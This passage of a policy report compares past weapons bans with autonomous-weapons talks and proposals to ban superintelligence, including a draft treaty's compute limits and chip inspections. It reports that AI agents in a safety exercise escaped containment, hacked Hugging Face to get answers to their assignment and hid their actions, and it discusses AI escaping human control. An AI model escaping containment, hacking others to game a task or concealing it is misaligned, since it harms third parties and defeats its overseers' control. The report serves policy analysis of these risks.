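The talks ran past their Friday deadline and ended early on Saturday, November 21. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told the news agency AFP that delegates chose the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expected the coming work to determine which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate. Delegates therefore kept the two-tier idea but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The expert group will recommend whether its text should become a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework.

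Ziegler records that Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome watered down. The new mandate is some progress, since the experts can now draft a whole instrument instead of a list of elements. But like the 2023 mandate, it leaves the nature of the instrument open, and the states that opposed a treaty can still block one in 2028.

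Public opinion seems unlikely to change their position soon. An October 2026 poll by the survey company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany. The question was about controlling the weapons, not banning them, and the poll did not cover the United States or Russia.

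### Whether blinding lasers are a precedent

In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued that the ban on blinding lasers was a model for autonomous weapons. States had banned the lasers before there were thousands of victims, and a ban on autonomous weapons could leave other military robots and civilian technology legal, as the laser ban had done for laser rangefinders. They acknowledged that autonomous weapons could change warfare far more than blinding lasers would have, but saw this as a reason to act sooner.

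A ban on autonomous weapons can be expected to meet more resistance than the ban on blinding lasers did, since armies had little use for the lasers. Crootof answered the argument that the laser ban was a precedent the same year, concluding that only one of twelve conditions associated with successful bans favored a ban on autonomous weapons. The weapons were notorious enough to have provoked a campaign, but they were also useful, new, potentially disruptive and hard to define, and some were already in service. Crootof's *The Killer Robots Are Here* centers on this last point and argues that states should work on regulating the weapons.

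In one paper, the ICRC still cites the ban on blinding lasers as a success and argues that bans work best before armies field a weapon, because governments then find it easier to comply. But in the same paper it calls increasingly autonomous weapons "a fact of contemporary conflicts". The laser precedent is therefore useful mainly for autonomous weapons that armies have not yet adopted widely, such as those that search for people or keep learning during an attack.

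The landmine may be a better precedent. An antipersonnel mine is, by the ICRC's definition, a crude autonomous weapon that targets people, and most states banned it after trying limits on its use and finding them inadequate. A drawback of this precedent is that five European states have left the ban since 2025 out of fear of Russia, which is now using drones on a large scale.

### A duty of control, dignity and majority voting

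In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. They concluded that campaigners were copying earlier successes too closely, and suggested three changes.

The first approach was to replace the ban on a class of weapon with a positive duty to keep humans in control. Unlike a mine, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. A duty of control would apply to a drone, a tank or a missile without anyone having to decide whether it was "fully autonomous". It would also still apply as technology changed, much as the general-purpose criterion does for germs and chemicals.

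But governments would still have to decide how much control is enough. The operator of the jammed drone in Ukraine could claim to have kept control by choosing the target, despite being unable to stop the attack. A Phalanx crew could also claim control because it can stop the gun, although it does not choose each target. A general duty would therefore need specific rules on time, area and supervision, which the ICRC's restrictions would help provide.

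Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and to argue from human dignity instead. The claim may be true of many systems now, but better sensors and software could weaken it, and some governments already argue that autonomous weapons will make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. The dignity argument holds that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, even if it picks the right target, because it cannot understand what it means to end a life.

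The dignity argument does not depend on how accurate the weapon is, but it has other weaknesses. An artillery shell does not understand death either, and it may kill a soldier the gunners never saw. Defenders can reply that the gunners at least decided to fire at that place and time, but a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a trench for five minutes has made a similar decision. The argument is stronger when the weapon searches a large area for hours, because the human decision is then only loosely connected to the death.

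The dignity argument is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's distinction between people and objects, because an autonomous weapon that attacks a tank will probably kill its crew, whom no human selected either. The distinction makes more sense as a practical rule, because tanks are easier to identify than combatants and their crews cannot surrender in the same way as a soldier on foot.

Rosert and Sauer's third suggestion was to look for a forum where a majority could decide. States have not acted on it, although the campaign has largely moved toward the first suggestion.

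### Testing a full ban and a narrower one

The table applies the six features from the comparison of earlier weapons to two possible bans. One would cover all autonomous weapons, as the ICRC defines them, and the other would cover only those that target people.

| Feature | Ban on all autonomous weapons | Ban on those that target people |
|---|---|---|
| Low or replaceable military value | No | Partly |
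| Clear boundary | No | No |
| Carve-out | No | Yes |
| Harm tied to the weapon | Partly | Yes |
| Not yet deployed | No | Partly |
| No veto | No | Only in a stand-alone process |

#### A full ban

There is little case for a full ban on autonomous weapons. Warships rely on automatic guns because a crew may not react fast enough to a missile, and no close-range defense without similar automation works as well. Armies also value weapons that can hunt radars or attack vehicles despite jamming. Banning all of these would resemble Britain's failed proposal to abolish submarines.

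The boundary is unclear because it depends on software. A full ban also has no exception for missile defenses, and adding one would move drafters toward a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The risk to civilians varies too. A Phalanx in open water is unlikely to hit a civilian, while a drone searching a town for vehicles might hit several.

#### A ban on weapons that target people

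A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people would let armies keep the missile defenses and radar-hunting drones they value. The harm it addressed would also depend less on how the weapon was used, since even a drone sent against enemy soldiers in an otherwise empty area could kill one who was trying to surrender.

The military value of drones that choose their own targets is disputed. In Ukraine, drones often target soldiers on foot or on motorcycles, and jamming makes remotely steered drones unreliable. An army that could release dozens of drones to find soldiers without human control would need fewer pilots and no radio links. But it can get part of the benefit without letting drones choose their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's success rate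 from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Much of that gain comes from drones that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen, a use the ICRC's proposed ban would permit.

With this substitute, a person must still find and mark each target, so one operator cannot attack many targets at once. Jamming may also cut the link before the drone is close enough for anyone to pick a target. These limits would most affect an army short of soldiers, and a government in that position is least likely to give up a weapon.

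The narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, does little to solve the problem of definition. Software that recognizes vehicles can often be trained to recognize people, and investigators may not be able to tell from a wrecked drone which it was built to target. The ICRC's wording covers weapons "used" against people as well as those "designed" for it, which closes a gap left by the ban on blinding lasers. But investigators would then have to establish what the user intended, such as whether a drone that hit a motorcycle was meant to attack the vehicle or its rider.

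#### What battlefield use has changed

The older judgments were made when there was little evidence from combat. As late as 2021, Defense One wrote that autonomous weapons existed on the battlefield only "in extremely limited circumstances". That year a UN panel reported that in 2020 forces in Libya had used loitering munitions that could attack without a data link, but it did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person on its own.

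By 2026 that description was out of date. The ICRC still finds that most autonomous weapons attack military objects away from civilians, and that operators supervise almost all of them during use. But it also describes armies loosening those limits by using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more places. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. These reports make it less likely that a ban could come before such weapons harm anyone, though they do not show how widely armies now use weapons that search for people.

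Some of Crootof's conditions have become more favorable to a ban since 2015. Far more governments are committed to new rules, and a ban on weapons that target people is narrower than the one campaigners first proposed. Civilian deaths could also give the campaign the kind of evidence that helped bring about the cluster munitions ban. But autonomous weapons have become more useful to armies, and more are in service. These last two changes matter more in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the United States and Russia can each block a treaty.

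The CCW cannot adopt even the narrower ban unless the United States and Russia both decide that they can do without autonomous weapons that target people. If they have not decided this by 2028, the CCW will probably produce voluntary guidelines or a protocol that bans little beyond what is already unlawful.

### A treaty without the main developers

The states that want a ban could leave the CCW and negotiate their own treaty, as they did with mines and cluster munitions. They could also ask the UN General Assembly to call a conference that decides by vote, which is how states negotiated the nuclear ban. They would have enough support. Four of the seven states behind the October proposal (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) belonged to the core group that ran the cluster munitions talks, as did Peru.

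Such a conference could probably adopt a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Most of the likely participants do not make advanced ones, so they would give up little now. Their votes would therefore be weaker evidence of the weapon's value than Britain's decision to give up cluster munitions, which required it to destroy weapons it owned. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and China probably would too.

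The treaty's influence on states outside it would depend largely on stigma, which works best when people can see a violation. A photograph of a bomblet in a field is evidence that someone used a banned weapon, but a destroyed house does not show whether a person or a program chose it as a target. A state outside the treaty could say that an operator had approved the strike, and outsiders could rarely disprove it. Parties could require their own forces to record who approved each attack, but they could not require this of anyone else.

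Cheap drones also change the incentives of smaller countries. Most governments and many armed groups can obtain autonomous drones, unlike nuclear weapons, so a small state has more reason both to fear them and to want them. In 1899 the Dutch delegate defended the submarine as the weapon of the weak, and governments that face a larger neighbor may come to see autonomous drones that way. Ukraine could hardly accept a ban while Russia refused one. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have just left the mine ban for the same reason, so they would probably not join a new treaty on a weapon they may need even more.

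A stand-alone treaty could still do some good without these countries. It would settle a definition, which CCW talks have not produced in more than a decade, and would stop its parties from making or exporting the banned systems. If it also forbade assistance, a party whose companies supplied sensors or targeting software would have to consider how the buyer planned to use them. Allies of the United States would want protection for joint operations, as they did in 2008. That protection could become a large loophole if American forces routinely used autonomous drones.

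The threat of a separate treaty might also improve the CCW's results. In 2007 the separate Oslo process led American officials to support negotiations on cluster munitions in the CCW. No rival process on autonomous weapons had begun by early December 2026, so the United States and Russia had less reason to compromise.

The supporters of a ban can therefore wait until the mandate ends in 2028 or start separate talks sooner. Waiting would show that they gave the CCW a fair chance, which may help persuade cautious governments such as France and Germany to follow them. But it would also give armies two more years to buy autonomous drones, train with them and build tactics around them. Starting sooner would shorten that time, though the first meetings might attract fewer states that have the weapons.

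## General-purpose AI and proposals to ban superintelligence, 2023–2026

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, so a treaty could not define it by a single function. The same model may write software, translate a contract and summarize intelligence reports for an army. Few people want to ban such models altogether, but since 2025 researchers, campaigners and some lawmakers have proposed banning superintelligence, AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

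A ban could cover general-purpose models themselves, superintelligence and the steps toward it, or particular uses of AI. Existing law mostly prohibits particular uses. Arthur Balfour argued in 1921 that the civilian uses of aircraft were too important to limit. The same objection would apply to a ban on general-purpose models, and more strongly, because companies and governments already use them every day.

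### Laws against particular uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain practices, and these bans took effect in February 2025. They include using AI to predict from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime, and using it to build face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The law also forbids systems that infer the emotions of employees or students from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

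The prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act leave the underlying model lawful. An employer may use a model to transcribe phone calls, but may not use the same model to judge from employees' voices whether they are angry. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, forbids dangerous germs except for peaceful purposes. The European approach suits a technology with many more good uses than bad ones, but it requires lawmakers to anticipate each bad use. The act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes.

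The United States and China have agreed on one limit on military AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and does not define human control, and neither country can check whether the other is complying. It was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Both remain free to use AI to detect an attack or to advise a president on how to respond, which could influence the decision almost as much as letting AI make it.

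### From a pause to a prohibition

The first widely noticed call to stop AI development was an open letter published in March 2023. It urged AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. The companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

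The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand. The prohibition would have no fixed end date, unlike the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, which was set to last five years.

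The statement left open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement could end. A council of experts might judge when development had become safe, but governments could disagree with the council about which risks mattered most. Companies with money at stake would also work to meet the agreement's conditions, whether or not the danger had fallen. A fixed time limit avoids these disputes, but developers could spend the waiting period preparing to race ahead. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits.

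### The draft treaty of November 2025

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but it did not describe how a ban would work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to show what a ban could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but consider superintelligence an exception. They add that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and that governments do not tolerate anything near that risk from nuclear power.

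The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause that nobody enforced in other countries would last perhaps a couple of years.

The draft by Scher and colleagues cites Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, as a precedent. The comparison fits in one respect, since states banned the lasers before any army had deployed them widely. But blinding lasers are devices with a known effect, and Protocol IV does not provide for inspections. A ban on superintelligence would have to restrict work that looks much like ordinary AI development, and the draft relies heavily on inspections to enforce it.

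#### Computing thresholds

Developers train a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behavior. Engineers measure the arithmetic in a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and anyone may do smaller ones. Other laws and bills set higher computing thresholds and attach different consequences to them. The table includes the AI bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and a 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI. The threshold for the 2025 bill comes from the legislative tracker Congress Docket.

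| Instrument | Operations used in training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2025 | More than 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10^25 | Extra safety duties for the developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 (bill) | 10^25 or more | Paused until a new department sets rules |
| US Senate bill, 2025 | More than 10^26 | Counts as an "advanced" system under the bill |

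The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft treaty would ban training new models of that size, while the 2026 bill would not pause such training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be the worse mistake.

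A count of operations is about as exact as the count of submunitions that separates legal from illegal cluster weapons. But limiting a shell to nine submunitions directly limits how many duds it can leave, while the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps changing. Finke points out that a cap on computing would not stop AI from improving, because developers would still find better data and methods. Suppose new methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. After two years, a training run just under the treaty's limit would produce a model that would have taken nine times as many operations when states signed the treaty.

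The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on AI methods that could lead toward superintelligence. This closes a gap in the computing limit but makes the boundary less clear, because a technique that makes training more efficient helps developers of hospital image-reading software as well as a company trying to build superintelligence.

#### Finding and watching the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from few manufacturers. Under the draft treaty, intelligence and law enforcement agencies would locate existing chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use, inspecting suspicious sites and encouraging whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory.

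Owners would have to keep any group of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden group could therefore evade the approval rule quickly but break the outright ban only slowly, unless its owner combined it with others.

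Inside monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of the checking.

The research ban would be harder to verify, because researchers can develop new ideas without a large building or much electricity. Inspectors would depend mainly on interviews and whistleblowers.

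#### Enforcement and withdrawal

Members of the agreement would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it, and could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could disrupt another country's attempt to build superintelligence. This power goes well beyond the Mine Ban Convention, whose parties can send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator. It is also risky, because a government might misjudge the purpose of a data center and use force over it.

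Some researchers have proposed giving each party a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that it could halt their work by withholding the key. Finke assumes that no such system exists and expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. He proposes letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest-built leading data center so far took about that long to construct. Withdrawal would let a member respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

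A right to withdraw would make an AI treaty easier to join, but members that feared losing a race would be the most likely to use it. Finland left the Mine Ban Convention for a similar reason, and Norway did not have to follow. But if the United States or China left the AI treaty, the other would probably have to leave too.

Scher and colleagues also listed drawbacks for countries that comply. A halt would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and hurting industry and financial markets. They judged their proposal technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but said that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will did not yet exist.

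### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and published its text on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement referred to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped containment and hacked the company to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing.

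The bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on systems at or above the 10^25 threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

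#### Defining superintelligence

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

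Whether a system counts as superintelligent depends largely on which humans a court or regulator compares it with. The best models of late 2026 might already beat an average adult at most computer tasks, but no developer has announced one that beats the leading experts in nearly every field. Regulators also could not directly test whether a system could disempower humanity, because a positive result would require the system to do so.

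#### The precursor traits

The bill is meant to solve this problem by banning systems that show warning signs. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even for internal use. The table shows five of these characteristics alongside examples of legitimate work that requires a similar ability.

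| Precursor trait | Legitimate work that calls for a similar ability |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Writing and testing code for a medical AI model |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Looking for weaknesses in a bank's network at its request |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Studying how a virus infects cells in order to make a vaccine |
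| Deceiving humans | Playing poker or a negotiation game |
| Modifying its own functions | Correcting a fault in its own software |

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the precursor list would outlaw the leading models already in use. It quotes the sponsors' press release, in which they warned that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Having one trait on the list would be enough to make a system illegal. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

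The clause covers systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research as well as those that automate "the process" of it. A defender of the bill could argue that automating the process means doing all of it, which no current model does, but that argument doesn't address acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason considers it debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but it would be hard to argue that the clause clearly excludes it.

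The criticism is therefore largely right about the wording. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but many of the models best suited to medical research would probably have at least one of the listed traits.

The negotiators of Protocol IV avoided this problem by banning only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Banning every laser that could blind would have outlawed the rangefinders that armies wanted to keep. The precursor list bans AI based on what it can do, and its text does not clearly support the exception for ordinary AI that Casar described.

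#### Narrower and broader alternatives

In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. He thought it might win some Republican support. It would not cover models that could only hack or deceive, but lawmakers would still have to distinguish a system that improves itself from one that helps engineers write code. The existing bill does not define recursive self-improvement.

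A bipartisan House proposal would regulate dangerous models without banning them in advance. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order the largest AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. The companies would have to build the means to do so. The government would not need to define superintelligence beforehand, but it would have to recognize the danger while a shutdown could still work.

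Sanders had earlier proposed restricting a physical input to AI, data centers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt construction of new ones until Congress passed AI safeguards. Inspectors can detect a new data center more easily than a new AI capability. But the moratorium would also affect ordinary AI services, and it would not stop companies from training models in existing data centers.

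Lawmakers in Britain have also proposed a ban on superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the bills in both countries were prompted by fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

### Why a purpose test does not fit

The general-purpose criterion, which bans a dual-use technology for all but listed peaceful or protective purposes, helped states ban biological and chemical weapons without closing laboratories. It fits proposals to ban superintelligence poorly, because their supporters fear what the technology could do, whatever its makers intend. A company might build superintelligence to cure cancer and still lose control of it, and a rule that allowed peaceful purposes would permit that project.

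The criterion for germs also limits quantity, so a very large stock can reveal a hostile purpose. A very large training run does not, because a drug company can always find a peaceful use for a more capable model.

A purpose test could still improve the bill's list of precursor traits. Congress could, for example, allow the use of a model with hacking skills to defend networks and forbid supplying it to criminals. That would deal with misuse by people, and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons, with or without AI. But a purpose test would do little about a system that acted against its operators' wishes.

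A ban on superintelligence must limit capability itself. But a developer cannot reliably measure a model's abilities until after training, when any violation has already happened. Scher and colleagues use the amount of computing as a substitute measure because inspectors can check it in advance. Lawmakers could set a safety margin by combining a limit on computing with regular tests during training. They would then have to decide which results should require the developer to stop, and companies would dispute the results.

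### How the features apply

The table applies the six features from the comparison of earlier weapons to three possible bans. The last column covers limits on large training runs and on systems with precursor traits.

| Feature | General-purpose AI | Superintelligence | Steps toward superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or replaceable value | No | Disputed | No |
| Clear boundary | No | No | Partly |
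| Carve-out | No | Yes | Partly |
| Harm tied to the technology | No | Disputed | Partly |
| Not yet deployed | No | Yes | No |
| No veto | Only without the main developers | Only without the main developers | Only without the main developers |

#### Value and control

In the earlier cases, states gave up a weapon only when enough of the negotiating governments thought they could do without it. President Donald Trump talks about AI in general as something a country cannot do without. Roll Call reports that he said in September 2026 that whoever wins the race for AI "wins", and that the United States would keep its lead over China. If he is right, a country that gave up the most capable systems would have no substitute for them, much as the nuclear powers see no substitute for nuclear deterrence.

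A system is of no use to an owner who cannot control it. Armies disliked chemical and biological weapons partly because they could harm the side that released them. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be far more dangerous to the side that built it. Training shapes a model's behavior by adjusting its weights, but nobody can read the weights well enough to know what goals the model will pursue in a new situation. A government that accepted this argument would have a selfish reason not to build superintelligence, even if a rival refused to sign a treaty.

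The evidence is not yet strong enough to establish that conclusion. The Hugging Face attack showed that a leading company could fail to contain its own agents, but not that nobody will ever control a more capable system. The comparison with gas also has a weakness, because a general could watch the wind blow gas back over the trenches, while governments may not see a superintelligence escape until it is too late to learn from it.

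Uncertainty about the outcome makes it hard to remove the incentive to build superintelligence. A government might think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of a decisive advantage, and still build it because it expects a rival to do so anyway. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI, has indicated that he joined the race partly because it would go on without him. For the same reason, even a government that considers superintelligence dangerous may oppose a ban unless it expects others to comply.

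#### Boundary, exceptions and harm

A ban on superintelligence would leave current AI legal, which is a large and valuable exception. But today's models are also the starting point for more capable ones, so an AI company can stop short of superintelligence only if someone decides which improved version of its product would qualify. The Pentagon did not face this problem in 1995, when it could cancel its blinding laser and keep its laser rangefinders.

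Whether the harm comes from the technology itself also depends on whether owners could control superintelligence, which is disputed. General-purpose models mostly cause harm through the way people use them, which is a reason to regulate use. If even careful owners could not control superintelligence, rules on use could not prevent the harm, and the case for a categorical ban would be much stronger.

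#### Timing and the veto

No army or company has deployed superintelligence, so in principle states could still ban it early, as they did blinding lasers. They have much less time to set early limits on the steps toward it, because companies already sell models that exceed the draft treaty's training limit, and many of their customers would resist being denied better versions.

States could adopt a ban through a stand-alone process without American or Chinese consent, but it would resemble the nuclear ban treaty, which binds none of the countries that have nuclear weapons. Only a few parties are essential, though, so two governments could begin an agreement on AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on missiles, without first persuading all 128 members of the CCW.

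The concentrated supply of advanced chips also makes a ban easier to carry out, although it does not make governments want one. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments could therefore control these chips far more easily than napalm, which anyone can make from common ingredients. This advantage may be temporary, since Scher and colleagues warn that the longer states wait, the more chips will spread and supply bottlenecks will loosen.

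### Why verification is central

Delegates left production out of Protocol IV partly because they had no time to negotiate inspections. The omission did little harm, since a few hundred secret blinding lasers would hardly have changed the balance of power. A secret project to build superintelligence, however, could give one country a decisive lead. If the superintelligence escaped control, it could also endanger every country that had obeyed the ban. The threat of retaliation gave the 1925 ban on gas much of its force, but retaliation against a secret superintelligence project would probably come too late.

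A violation would also be harder to detect than the use of a mine or a cluster bomb. A company could train a superintelligent system and run it only inside its own data centers, to do research or design the next model, and outsiders might not notice. A ban on public release would therefore miss an important part of the danger, and the American bill rightly covers internal use.

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a ban can fail without inspections. AI training should be easier to detect than biological weapons work, because it currently takes thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. The finished model is harder to control, because it is a set of files that someone can copy onto a few storage drives, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model.

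Intrusive inspections can also expose secrets. The United States rejected a verification agreement for biological weapons in 2001 partly to protect commercial and defense secrets. Inspectors in an AI data center could learn even more, because the same chips may serve banks, drug companies and intelligence agencies. Inspectors who check only how the chips behave, and not the data or code, will learn fewer secrets but may miss a prohibited training run disguised as ordinary work.

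Progress in AI could also make a verification plan outdated before states adopt it. Scher and colleagues designed their limits for the methods of late 2025. If AI systems now help developers get more from each chip, as METR's estimate suggests, inspectors would have to watch smaller groups of chips than the draft assumes, and many more of them.

### Positions in late 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has endorsed a ban on superintelligence. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. After meeting Xi in Washington later that week, he said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". That phrase is compatible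 with a ban but does not commit China to one. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The two governments did agree to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they had not made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks had been launched, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China has called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

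Despite its name, the US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general, and it does not limit what either country may build. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and now calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese government's version of the agreement refers throughout to "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The dialogue's value may lie in what it leads to. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the two agreed on their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons.

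On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He has asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but his November appeal did not call for a ban on superintelligence.

The leading developers have mostly asked for regulation. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that Trump's resistance to oversight has put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology executives also urged the United Nations to act that September. But many AI companies still aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, so their support for rules does not imply that they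 support a ban.

Some of their employees do support one. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill, as did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself. Casar does not want to leave safety to the companies' promises. According to Roll Call, he said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Such commitments are a weak basis for a ban because a company can revise its policy more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

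The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Even some people who worry about superintelligence want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", and had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar says some critics, including people in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the government to seek one, but the domestic pause would start immediately.
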